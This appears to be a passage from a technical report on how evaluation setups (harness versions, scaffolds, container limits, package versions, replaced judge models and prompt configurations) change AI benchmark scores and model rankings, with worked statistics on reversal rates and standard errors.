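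Speed, like memory, can affect scores. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model replied more slowly when traffic was heavy. Slow replies leave the agent less time for the task, even if every reply is correct.

The benchmark's maintainers have since acted on this work. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the 28 tasks corrected in version 2.1 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. Other limits can still affect scores. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its maximum output. The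 maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, and doing so might have helped.

### What a Harbor task fixes

Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, stores each task as a folder of files. Harbor's *Task Structure* lists the main parts:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | The text that the agent receives |
| `task.toml` | Time limits, processors, memory, storage, internet access and the container image |
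| `environment/` | Instructions for building the container |
| `tests/` | A script that checks the result and writes a score, usually 1 or 0 |
| `solution/` | An optional reference solution for checking that the task works |

The user chooses the rest when starting a run. The example command from Terminal-Bench has five options:

| Option | What it selects | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `-d` | The tasks and their version | Terminal-Bench 4.0.0 |
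| `-e` | The service that runs the containers | Modal |
| `-a` | The scaffold | Claude Code |
| `-m` | The model | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| `-k` | The number of attempts per task | 5 |

The command does not state a version for Claude Code, so two people who run it months apart may not get the same scaffold.

The memory figure in a task file does not settle how the container behaves. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, the user can apply it in five ways:

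| Policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| `limit` | Sets a hard limit only |
| `request` | Reserves the amount but sets no limit |
| `guarantee` | Reserves the amount and uses it as the hard limit |
| `auto` | Leaves the choice to the container service |
| `ignore` | Does not pass the figure on |

The `guarantee` policy reproduces the strict setting that caused Anthropic's crashes. A task file has only one memory figure, so its author cannot set both a 2 GB reservation and a 6 GB limit, as Anthropic's advice would require. If the author omits the figure, the container service uses its default. Users can also override the figure from the command line.

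Other software can run the same task folder differently. Harbor's *Overview* describes tasks as independent of the Harbor framework, and a separate tool, Inspect Harbor, lets UK AISI's Inspect run them. But Inspect Harbor's *Task Format* notes that the tool ignores the agent's time limit, so a slow agent could fail a task in Harbor and pass it in Inspect.

The container image may change too. The example in Harbor's documentation identifies an image by a tag, a name that its owner can later attach to a different image. A digest is safer because it is computed from the image's contents and changes whenever they do. Even if the image stays the same, what an agent downloads during the task can change. Nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 developed faults after outside software changed, although the maintainers had kept the images unchanged.

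### What a common scaffold fixes

SWE-bench's developers offer mini-SWE-agent as a standard scaffold for comparing models. On the SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard, every model gets the same prompt and has a command line as its only tool. The temperature is 0 for models that allow it. A version number identifies the code, and the developers say they do not tune the setup to raise scores.

This removes most differences between scaffolds, but the model's provider, its reasoning effort and the computer can still vary. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Opus 4.5 at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning. Similar runners have further settings. In EvalScope's version of an agentic SWE-bench test, users can change the maximum number of steps (250 by default), the time limit for each command (60 seconds), the format in which the model issues commands,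 and whether to download the container images or build them locally.

Commercial scaffolds can hide settings that an evaluator wants to control. Claude Code's command line does not expose every sampling setting, so *LongHorizon-Harness* used a small program between Claude Code and the model to set the temperature and output limit. The paper also gives the exact version of Claude Code, which someone repeating the test would need.

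### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about 10 points. The reports used different scaffolds, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not tell which score to cite, even after spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code.

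They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks, including MMLU. For each paper and its public code, one auditor graded five kinds of information as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1):

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
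| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types and counts of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average over papers | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its container by a digest, and none gave the cost of running the models. The scaffold category, which applies only to agents, raised the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi say it lowered it. In their own figures, the agent papers scored higher in that category than overall, and the papers' average would fall to 0.36 without it.

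The audit is a pilot with a small sample, and several grades were close calls. It covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some of which predate today's scaffolds, but not the many later papers that report scores on those benchmarks. The low grades reflect missing information and do not show that anyone ran an experiment badly.

Some recent evaluators disclose much more. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) documents the models, scaffolds and settings for each agent in its appendices. CAIS reports 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and a 100-minute limit for each SWE-Bench Pro task, but does not say whether the 16 GB was a reservation, a hard limit or both.

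## How a setup changes over time

Even a complete description of a setup goes out of date. Developers correct harness code and task definitions, software packages change, and companies replace the models they host, while the benchmark keeps its name. Someone who follows the original instructions a year later may therefore run a different test.

### Harness code: the leaderboard correction of 2023

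In 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard showed a low MMLU score of 48.8 for LLaMA-65B. While Hugging Face was investigating the score, contributors to the evaluation harness rewrote its MMLU task to match the benchmark's original code.

They also fixed a tokenization fault. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, one user linked the fault to how the harness encoded the prompt and the answer. LLaMA's tokenizer treats spaces differently from many other tokenizers, so code that worked for other models could lower LLaMA's scores.

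The leaderboard was running commit 441e6ac of the harness, a saved state of its code identified by that hash. The same user reported that a later commit raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and LLaMA-65B's MMLU score to 63.7. MMLU was one of four benchmarks on the leaderboard, so its rise of 14.9 points would add only 3.7 points to LLaMA-65B's overall average. If the user meant overall averages, the corrections probably raised scores on other benchmarks too.

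Matching one published score did not prove that a setup was right. Participants in the discussion also mentioned separate code by a researcher named Yao, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63 but Falcon-40B only 49. Hugging Face's staff rejected Yao's code because it had models write their answers instead of comparing probabilities. HELM also had models write their answers but gave Falcon-40B 57.1, so Yao's code probably differed in some other way.

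Hugging Face decided to rerun the full leaderboard with the new harness code and expected the results to appear over several weeks. A leaderboard score from that summer is therefore hard to interpret without its date or the harness commit.

Knowing the harness's commit hash did not always let users reproduce a score. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user ran LLaMA-7B on MMLU with the commit that Hugging Face named and got 35.6, but the leaderboard had shown 38.3. The gap is too large to be sampling error on 14,079 questions. The leaderboard had since stopped showing 38.3, so that score may have come from a different version.

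Some of the leaderboard's code was also outside the harness. *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023) explains that Hugging Face's staff processed the harness's results with their own code and calculated the displayed MMLU score in the web page's code. A user who ran the same harness commit would get the score for each subject but not the MMLU score shown on the leaderboard.

### Software packages and hosting: the HELM rerun

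To test how well published results can be reproduced, Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three open models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the score of each item with Stanford's published records.

They first converted both sets of records to a common format, then matched items by a hash of the full prompt and the first correct reference answer. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a match means both runs used the same prompt and the same reference answer.

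The three models and 14 benchmarks gave 42 comparisons, and items matched in 39 of them. For those 39, Batzner and colleagues calculated the share of scores that were the same in both runs. They compared scores, not texts, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two listings describe the same product. Both runs had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but not one pair of hashes matched. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs with pandas, a Python library for handling data, and then draws items from it with a fixed random seed. The seed fixes which positions HELM draws, not which products are there. In this invented example, the seed selects positions 2 and 4:

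| Position | Older pandas | Newer pandas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cameras | Two radios |
| **2** | **Two kettles** | **Two cameras** |
| 3 | Two radios | Two kettles |
| **4** | **Two phones** | **Two printers** |
| 5 | Two printers | Two phones |

The data files, the seed and the HELM settings are the same, but the test contains different products. To confirm the cause, Batzner and colleagues ran HELM in two software environments. The one with pandas 2.0.3 reproduced the published selection, and the one with pandas 2.3.3 reproduced their own. The environments also had different versions of NumPy, a numerical library, but they attribute the change to the order of the rows in pandas.

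HELM numbers the items by position after drawing them, so anyone who had matched the two runs by ID number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without getting an error message. Matching by hash can also fail, because the hash covers the whole prompt. If the few-shot examples also changed, an item that appeared in both runs would not match.

Among the matched items, the published records and the rerun differed most for Pythia on a test of reasoning from facts and rules. Pythia's answers in the published records are empty and score 0, but in the rerun it produced answers and got some right. Both runs used greedy decoding, a limit of 20 tokens and a line break as the stop text.

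Lower-level HELM files show that the model did write something in the original run. Each reply began with a line break, so HELM cut it off before the first word. The published zeros are therefore weak evidence about Pythia's reasoning. In the original run, HELM version 0.3.0 sent the requests to the provider Together.ai because the settings did not specify where to run the model, while the rerun used Hugging Face's transformers library on a local machine.

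On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed for 92.2% of Pythia's items, 92.0% of Vicuna's and 92.7% of Falcon's. This does not point to a fault, because WikiFact uses a temperature of 1.0. If a model has a chance p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)²

If every item had a 4% chance of success, the runs would agree on 0.04² + 0.96², or about 92%, of items. When the chance varies between items, the average agreement is:

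p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2 Var(p)

Here p̄ is the average chance of success. The variance raises agreement because models nearly always get very easy items right and very hard items wrong. The real comparison was also slightly uneven, because the published records contain only one answer per item, while the rerun has all five that the settings specified.

Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether the model files, numerical precision, tokenizer or inference software caused them.

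For results to be directly comparable, runs need the same package versions and the same way of running the model, as well as the same framework. Both runs in this experiment used HELM, and that was not enough, although Mai and Liang wrote in 2024 that results from the same open-source framework can be directly compared across models.

### Hosted models and judges

Evaluators cannot restore a hosted model after its owner withdraws it, the way a harness developer can restore an old version of pandas. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran into this problem in *CARE-MH* when they tried to reproduce three benchmarks of mental-health advice, each of which uses some models to write replies to people seeking support and others to judge the replies.

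The two original judges for MentalChat16K, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, were no longer available. Sprigler and colleagues followed the companies' guidance and replaced them with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that the newer judges gave the same replies lower scores on nearly all seven criteria. Scores for active listening, empathy and a holistic approach fell most, while those for safety and open-mindedness changed less.

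The replies may not have been the same. Sprigler and colleagues describe them as identical, but also say that they could not generate six of the 2,000 MentalChat16K replies. This suggests that they generated new replies, which they could not have shown to the old judges. If the older scores come from the original benchmark paper, different replies could explain part of the drop. Stricter judging is still a likely explanation, because scores fell on nearly all criteria with both judges.

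The two new judges also differed from each other. On a 1-to-10 scale for active listening, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the small model Samantha-v1.11 an average of 3.13, and GPT-4.1 gave it 4.81. They gave Mistral's instruction-tuned model nearly the same score, 7.12 and 7.11. Subtracting a fixed amount from one judge's scores would therefore not convert them into the other's.

Replacing a model can require other changes to the setup. Some of the newer models used up the old output limit on reasoning and returned empty or incomplete text, so Sprigler and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens. In another benchmark, GPT-5 was one of the judges and required a temperature of 1, while the other judges used 0.

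When a judge was still available, its scores could be very stable. On MentalBench, the second benchmark, GPT-4o gave unchanged models nearly the same scores as before. On the third, CounselBench, most differences from the original scores were below 0.05, including some with replacement models.

MentalBench scores for the open models DeepSeek-LLaMA and Qwen-3 differed from the original ones by more than 1 point on some criteria, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sprigler and colleagues suspect that the available versions behave differently from those in the original test. They asked the benchmark's creators where the models had come from but got no reply.

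Another possible cause is the output limit, which stayed at 512 tokens for these models. Both models can write out their reasoning before answering, which may have left few tokens for advice. Whatever the cause, a name such as "Qwen-3" does not specify the model files or whether reasoning was on.

Evaluators sometimes replace a judge to improve a benchmark. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes how this coding benchmark switched to a panel of judge models to make its results less variable. It also began to run each model three times and report pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once, and pass^3, the share solved all three times. A model with an independent 60% chance of solving each task on each run would average 93.6% on pass@3 and 21.6% on pass^3. Readers need to know which measure and which judges a score is based on.

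### Several changes at once: Epoch AI and SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI revised its version of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Epoch AI lists these changes:

| Version | Date in 2026 | What changed | Effect on scores, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 12 February | Scaffold, environments and token limits | Significant improvement |
| 2.0.1 | 13 February | A newer version of Inspect | None expected |
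| 2.0.2 | 13 February | Claude Code and Codex as extra scaffolds, newer OpenAI tools, a corrected token count for Google models | None expected for existing scores |
| 2.0.3 | 6 March | Simpler code for giving tools to newer OpenAI models | None expected |

The change log does not give scores from before and after version 2.0.0, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or which of the three changes caused it. Someone who compared an Epoch AI score from 2025 with one from March 2026 could mistake the effect of the new setup for progress in the models.

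Epoch AI reduced this risk by rerunning key models and showing only results from version 2.0.0 onwards in its default graph. The smaller updates are harder to judge, because "none expected" is a prediction. The pandas update that replaced every Entity-Matching item would also have looked harmless. Rerunning one or two models after each update would test the prediction with little compute.

The set of problems has also changed. Anthropic left out 11 of the 500 problems when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but later repaired its setup and used all 500. Epoch AI calculates that the problems it leaves out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller.

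### What each safeguard pins

To pin part of a setup is to specify its exact version, so that a later run uses the same one. No single identifier covers everything:

| Safeguard | What it keeps the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash of the harness | The harness code and its built-in task files | Packages, data and any code outside the harness |
| Task version number | The task definition, if its author updates the number | Shared harness code |
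| Dataset revision | The data files | The order and selection of items after loading |
| Lock file, a list of exact package versions | pandas, the inference engine and other packages | Hosted models and hardware |
| Container digest | The files and packages in the container image | Downloads during the run, hosted models and hardware |
| Model revision | The weights of an open model | The software that runs them |
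| Stored prompts and outputs | The record of what the model received and wrote | Any later run |

A lock file, a container, or saving the 1,000 selected items as a separate dataset would have prevented the Entity-Matching problem. Pinning the dataset revision would not have, because the files were the same. None of these measures would have fixed Pythia's empty replies, since the model was running on another company's servers.

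Containers are particularly useful for coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI builds its containers from the package lists in SWE-bench 2.1.0, so a new Python release should not affect them.

A harness's version number may not identify all the software used in an evaluation. Since December 2025, installing lm-eval-harness has not installed the transformers library. According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), users install transformers, vLLM or another backend separately. Two people with version 0.4.12 can therefore run a model with different versions of vLLM. Users can pin an open model by adding its revision to the command. For example, `revision=step100000` selects a particular stage of Pythia's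 training.

A task's version number can also be missing from the harness's output. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user couldn't match the Open LLM Leaderboard's results with the latest version of the harness and asked for the exact commit. The output listed the version of the leaderboard's MATH-Hard test, a group of smaller tasks, as "N/A".

For hosted models, the closest equivalent to a revision is a name with a date, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, but some names, such as `gemini-2.5-pro`, have no date. Epoch AI runs most of its own benchmarks at each company's default temperature, so its setup would change if a company changed that default. Epoch AI publishes task definitions that are extremely close to the code it ran and plans to give the exact code version for each run.

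Stored outputs let people reuse a run after the setup has changed. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed code from Epoch AI's earlier agent runs. The code had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers judged whether they would accept it into their projects. They reviewed solutions to 95 of the 500 problems, and METR could use existing solutions instead of paying for new agent runs.

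But evaluators can't always publish outputs. Epoch AI withholds its logs for one mathematics benchmark because of a copyright question. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows only the answers to ten public questions, since publishing the rest could leak the problems into training data.

### Correcting a faulty task

When maintainers correct a fault in a benchmark, new scores become more accurate but are no longer comparable with old ones. If they leave the fault in place, the scores remain comparable but are all partly wrong.

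Rerunning every model, as Hugging Face did in 2023, solves both problems but can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 model-benchmark pairs in their collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, or at most $1.60 per pair. They call this a large underestimate. It assumes 1,000 short questions per benchmark and 20-token answers, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and a single agent run can cost hundreds of dollars. Models that their owners have withdrawn cannot be rerun.

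If only the scoring is wrong, maintainers can rescore the stored outputs without running the model again. After Meta pointed out a problem in how the Open LLM Leaderboard read answers to MATH questions, Hugging Face extracted the answers again from the saved text. Rescoring can create a new inconsistency if the maintainers don't update everything. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, MaziyarPanahi reported that the leaderboard showed a score of 0.31 for Llama-3.1-70B, while the published file of individual results gave a much lower one. A Hugging Face employee suggested that the team had updated the scores but perhaps not the file.

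Dual reporting means publishing a score under both the old and the new version. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards give a second score whenever a cleaner subset of the problems exists, along with the results of audits and checks for leaked answers. An evaluator who has kept the result for each problem can calculate the second score without running the model again.

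When the prompt, scaffold or time limit changes, dual reporting means running some models under both the old and new versions. The results show how much the new setup changes those models' scores, but they may not be enough to convert other old scores. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 under the old version and 62, 68 and 74 under the new one. The gains are 12, 8 and 4 points, so adding the average gain of 8 to a withdrawn model's old score could be wrong by several points.

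Version labels take almost no effort to add and work even when nobody can rerun the old models. Batzner and colleagues never edit a result after accepting it. To correct one, they add a new record linked to the original, and they mark faulty records as retracted instead of deleting them. If an agent's developers complained that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the result, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one. Batzner and colleagues call this a proposal because no such dispute has come up yet.

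Version labels help only if people quote them with the score. They are most useful when combined with reruns of the models people still compare, because readers can then compare current models under one version and look up older models under another.

Maintainers can also stop adding results. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, has archived its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and kept the old scores online. By September 2026 the top three models on it had scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so new entries would have added little information. Archiving avoids mixing the old scores with results from a later setup, but anyone who wants to add a new model has to rebuild the old setup first.

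## When a change of setup reverses a model comparison

If a new setup changes every model's score by the same amount, the new scores no longer match the old ones, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse when the setup helps one model more than another, as when full-answer scoring on MMLU put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B.

To separate the two cases, write the expected score of model m under configuration c as:

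s(m, c) = overall mean + a_m + b_c + g_mc

Here a_m is the model's general strength, b_c is how easy the configuration is for all models, and g_mc is any extra effect of this configuration on this model. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives:

s(A, c) − s(B, c) = (a_A − a_B) + (g_Ac − g_Bc)

The shared effect b_c cancels, so only the g terms can reverse the order. In this invented example, the second setup is harder for both models and the third is harder mainly for A:

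| Setup | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| 2 | 62 | 58 | +4 |
| 3 | 62 | 65 | −3 |

### The error of a difference on shared questions

Before blaming the setup for a reversal, an evaluator has to rule out chance. If both models answered the same n questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and computing the standard error of those differences, d:

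SE = sqrt(Var(d)/n)

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the difference d is zero on questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If only A is right on a share u of the questions and only B is right on a share v, then Var(d) = u + v − (u − v)².

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 66% on the same 1,000 questions. Only A is right on 12% of the questions, and only B is right on 8%. The per-question difference in score has a variance of 0.1984, so the standard error of A's lead is 1.4 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from −0.1 to 8.1 points. Because that interval includes zero, it would be unclear which model is better.

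A reader without the question-level results can get the same figure from the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores:

SE = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

In the example, r is 0.54. Developers rarely publish this correlation, and Miller asks them to report it along with the difference and its standard error.

Miller also works out how many questions a comparison needs. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the smallest difference an evaluator could detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

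### Why more questions do not help

Adding questions shrinks the standard error but leaves the g terms as they were. Suppose A's true lead is 2 points under one setup and −3 points under another, and the differences have a variance of 0.2. If each evaluator happens to observe exactly the true lead, the 95% intervals are:

| Questions | Standard error | A's lead, first setup | A's lead, second setup |
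|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | −6.8 to 10.8 | −11.8 to 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 | −5.8 to −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 to 2.9 | −3.9 to −2.1 |

With 100 questions, neither evaluator can name a winner. With 10,000, both can, and they name different ones.

Reducing this uncertainty takes more setups. If A's lead varies between setups with a standard deviation of τ, and an evaluator runs the same n questions under k randomly chosen setups, the variance of the average lead is roughly Var(d)/n + τ²/k. With 10,000 questions and τ = 3 points, the standard error is about 3.0 points for one setup and 1.0 for ten. Gu and colleagues use similar reasoning in OLMES, their proposed standard, which uses only 1,000 questions for most large benchmarks because the effects of prompt formatting and other choices would outweigh the precision gained from more questions.

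### SafetyRepro: three models in 612 tests

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, counted reversals on benchmarks that people cite as evidence about a model's safety. They tested the chat versions of three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests). Each test used the same 292 or 295 items throughout. The configurations combined these choices:

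| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Minimal, with a role, with detailed instructions, or step by step |
| Decoding | Greedy, temperature 0.3 or temperature 0.7 |
| Few-shot examples | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring | Generative or likelihood |

Generative scoring allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Likelihood scoring doesn't involve sampling, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with likelihood scoring, so it has only 12. The three models therefore produced 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 results.

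For each pair of models, let N+ be the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher and N− the number in which the second does. With |C| configurations in total, the rate of reversal is:

min(N+, N−) / |C|

A rate of 0 means that the order never reverses, though the models may tie. The maximum is 0.5, when each model leads in half of the configurations. The table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark and the number of different rankings of the three models, out of six possible:

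| Benchmark | Configurations against the majority | Rate | Rankings that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 23 of 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | 21 of 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 17 of 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 14 of 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 of 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, one model of the pair led in 23 configurations and the other in at most 25. Someone who knew the winner under one configuration could predict the winner under another hardly better than by flipping a coin. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. One of the six appeared only at temperature 0.7, which Li and colleagues consider less standard than their other decoding settings.

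The rate counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of fifty, so some of these reversals may be near-ties. Li and colleagues checked four TruthfulQA configurations, all greedy and without few-shot examples, on three random subsets that each contained 80% of the items. The rankings were the same in every subset, apart from one tie between Qwen and Yi:

| Template | Scoring | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
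| Minimal | Generative | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Minimal | Likelihood | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed | Generative | Qwen, Yi, Mistral |
| Detailed | Likelihood | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

Every model came both first and last at least once. The subsets overlap heavily, so this is a weak check, but it suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the TruthfulQA result.

Part of the instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. On TruthfulQA, the ranking was the same in all 12 configurations that used likelihood scoring, while the reversal rate with generative scoring was 13 of 36. Using only one scoring method did not help on ToxiGen, where the reversal rate was 5 of 12 with likelihood scoring and 13 of 36 with generative scoring.

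Some configurations probably measured very little. Each of the three models had a lowest score of 50.5% on both ToxiGen and XSTest, about what guessing would give on a two-way question. The step-by-step template also led to replies that the scoring code couldn't read. When Li and colleagues excluded configurations in which the code failed on more than 5% of any model's replies, all six possible rankings of the models on XSTest still occurred.

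An earlier version of their own code cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the question and kept the few-shot examples. After they fixed this and seven other faults, one score changed by 51 points.

The models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits. In a smaller set of tests with 16-bit weights, the ranking matched in 17 of 18 cases and the median score change was 1.7 points. However, Yi's score in one XSTest configuration fell from 70.5% to 49.8%. Larger models were steadier on only some benchmarks. Across four XSTest configurations, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 34.6 points for Qwen's 7B model and 6.8 for its 32B model. On TruthfulQA, the gap was wider for the 32B model, at 63.1 points compared with 49.4 for the 7B. Li and colleagues did not test closed models, and they chose the configurations by hand, so the rates don't estimate how often published comparisons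 are wrong.

### The same model in three harnesses

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in three harnesses with nominally the same settings: 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, no few-shot examples, 300 items and the same random seed.

| Harness | What it compares on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval-harness 0.4.5 | Probabilities of the full answers | 46.0% | Not included |
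| HELM | Answers in its own joint multiple-choice format | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect 0.3.21 | Probabilities of the answer letters | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The gaps are 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Each harness drew its own 300 items, but that would explain only a few points of each gap. The prompts and chat templates also differed, and Li and colleagues could not separate these causes without rewriting the tasks.

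The 22-point gap between HELM and Inspect is larger than most differences between competing models, so comparing one model's HELM score with another's Inspect score is risky. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show a reversal.

### Reversals on ordinary leaderboard benchmarks

An earlier experiment found similar effects on MMLU. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 models from 2023 and made small changes to the test, some of which moved models by up to eight places. Shuffling the answer options on three subjects dropped Yi-6B from third to ninth, though the top two models kept their places. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, so some of the changes among closely ranked models may be due to chance.

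The results for the full benchmark show why option order affects models unequally. Llama-2-7B normally came last, with 41.8%. Its score rose to 66.4%, just ahead of Yi-34B, the usual leader, when the correct answer was always option A, and fell to 23.4% when it was always D. Llama-2-7B was strongly biased towards the first option, while most of the other models were not. Evaluators would not normally put every correct answer in the same position, but a smaller imbalance could still favour some models.

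Alzahrani and colleagues found that three other changes hardly affected the models' ranking: removing the subject's name from the instructions, replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", and using few-shot examples from unrelated subjects.

Rankings of newer models also change with the setup. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. Gemma-4-31B scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the configuration. Four models came first in at least one configuration, including Mixtral-8x7B, which was 11th in the reference setup.

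Four models won at least one of the 26 configurations, but two of them won 24, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won only one each, by one question and by three.

Parupudi also looked for questions that a model got right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. On questions that were stable for both models of a neighbouring pair, the two nearly tied, so almost all of their difference came from questions whose results changed with the setup. But this test for stability is very strict. In four of the pairs, only 75 to 158 questions passed it, and a model that scores 31% in one configuration can be right in all 26 on at most 31% of questions. The tie is therefore weak evidence that neighbouring models are equally good.

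Reversals also depend on the task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus under five wordings of a prompt, using 100 samples per task. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus placed anywhere from first to fourth. The ranking never changed on MT-Bench, a set of conversations.

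### Evidence that published comparisons can hold up

These experiments ask whether any reasonable setup would reverse a comparison. Epoch AI asked a different question: whether the setups that developers actually use give different results from an independent one. It compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own for eight models, one from each developer:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
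|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

No difference was larger than one standard error, and the models rank in the same order in both columns. The published score was higher for six of the eight models, and published scores averaged 0.7 points higher across all eight. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed.

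The significance test overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Epoch AI's standard errors include variation from which questions the benchmark contains, but both scores come from the same questions, so most of that variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The test could miss a small real difference, but it rules out a difference anywhere near the 22-point gaps between harnesses.

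The two sets of results are compatible. Epoch AI tested the best models from several large developers on one benchmark with short, easily checked answers. Li and colleagues tested small models and combined scoring methods that few people would compare directly. A change of setup is therefore less likely to reverse a comparison of two leading models on GPQA than a comparison of 7B models on TruthfulQA. Neither set of results covers agent benchmarks, where the scaffold can change scores by more than 10 points.

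### Three policies for a fair comparison

Evaluators can give every model the same setup, give each model its best setup, or average over many setups. In this invented example, each policy picks a different winner:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Setup 4 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **72** | 60 | 61 | 63 | 72 | 64 |
| B | 66 | 80 | 55 | 55 | **80** | 64 |
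| C | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 71 | **70** |

The best argument for a single fixed setup is that it makes scores from different teams comparable. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from six sources. Four of these sources included both Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B, and Llama scored higher in all four. But someone who took Falcon's 47.9 from Hugging Face's leaderboard and Llama's 43.2 from Mistral's paper would conclude that Falcon was better. OLMES prevents this by fixing the prompts, five hand-picked examples and the scoring formula for ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

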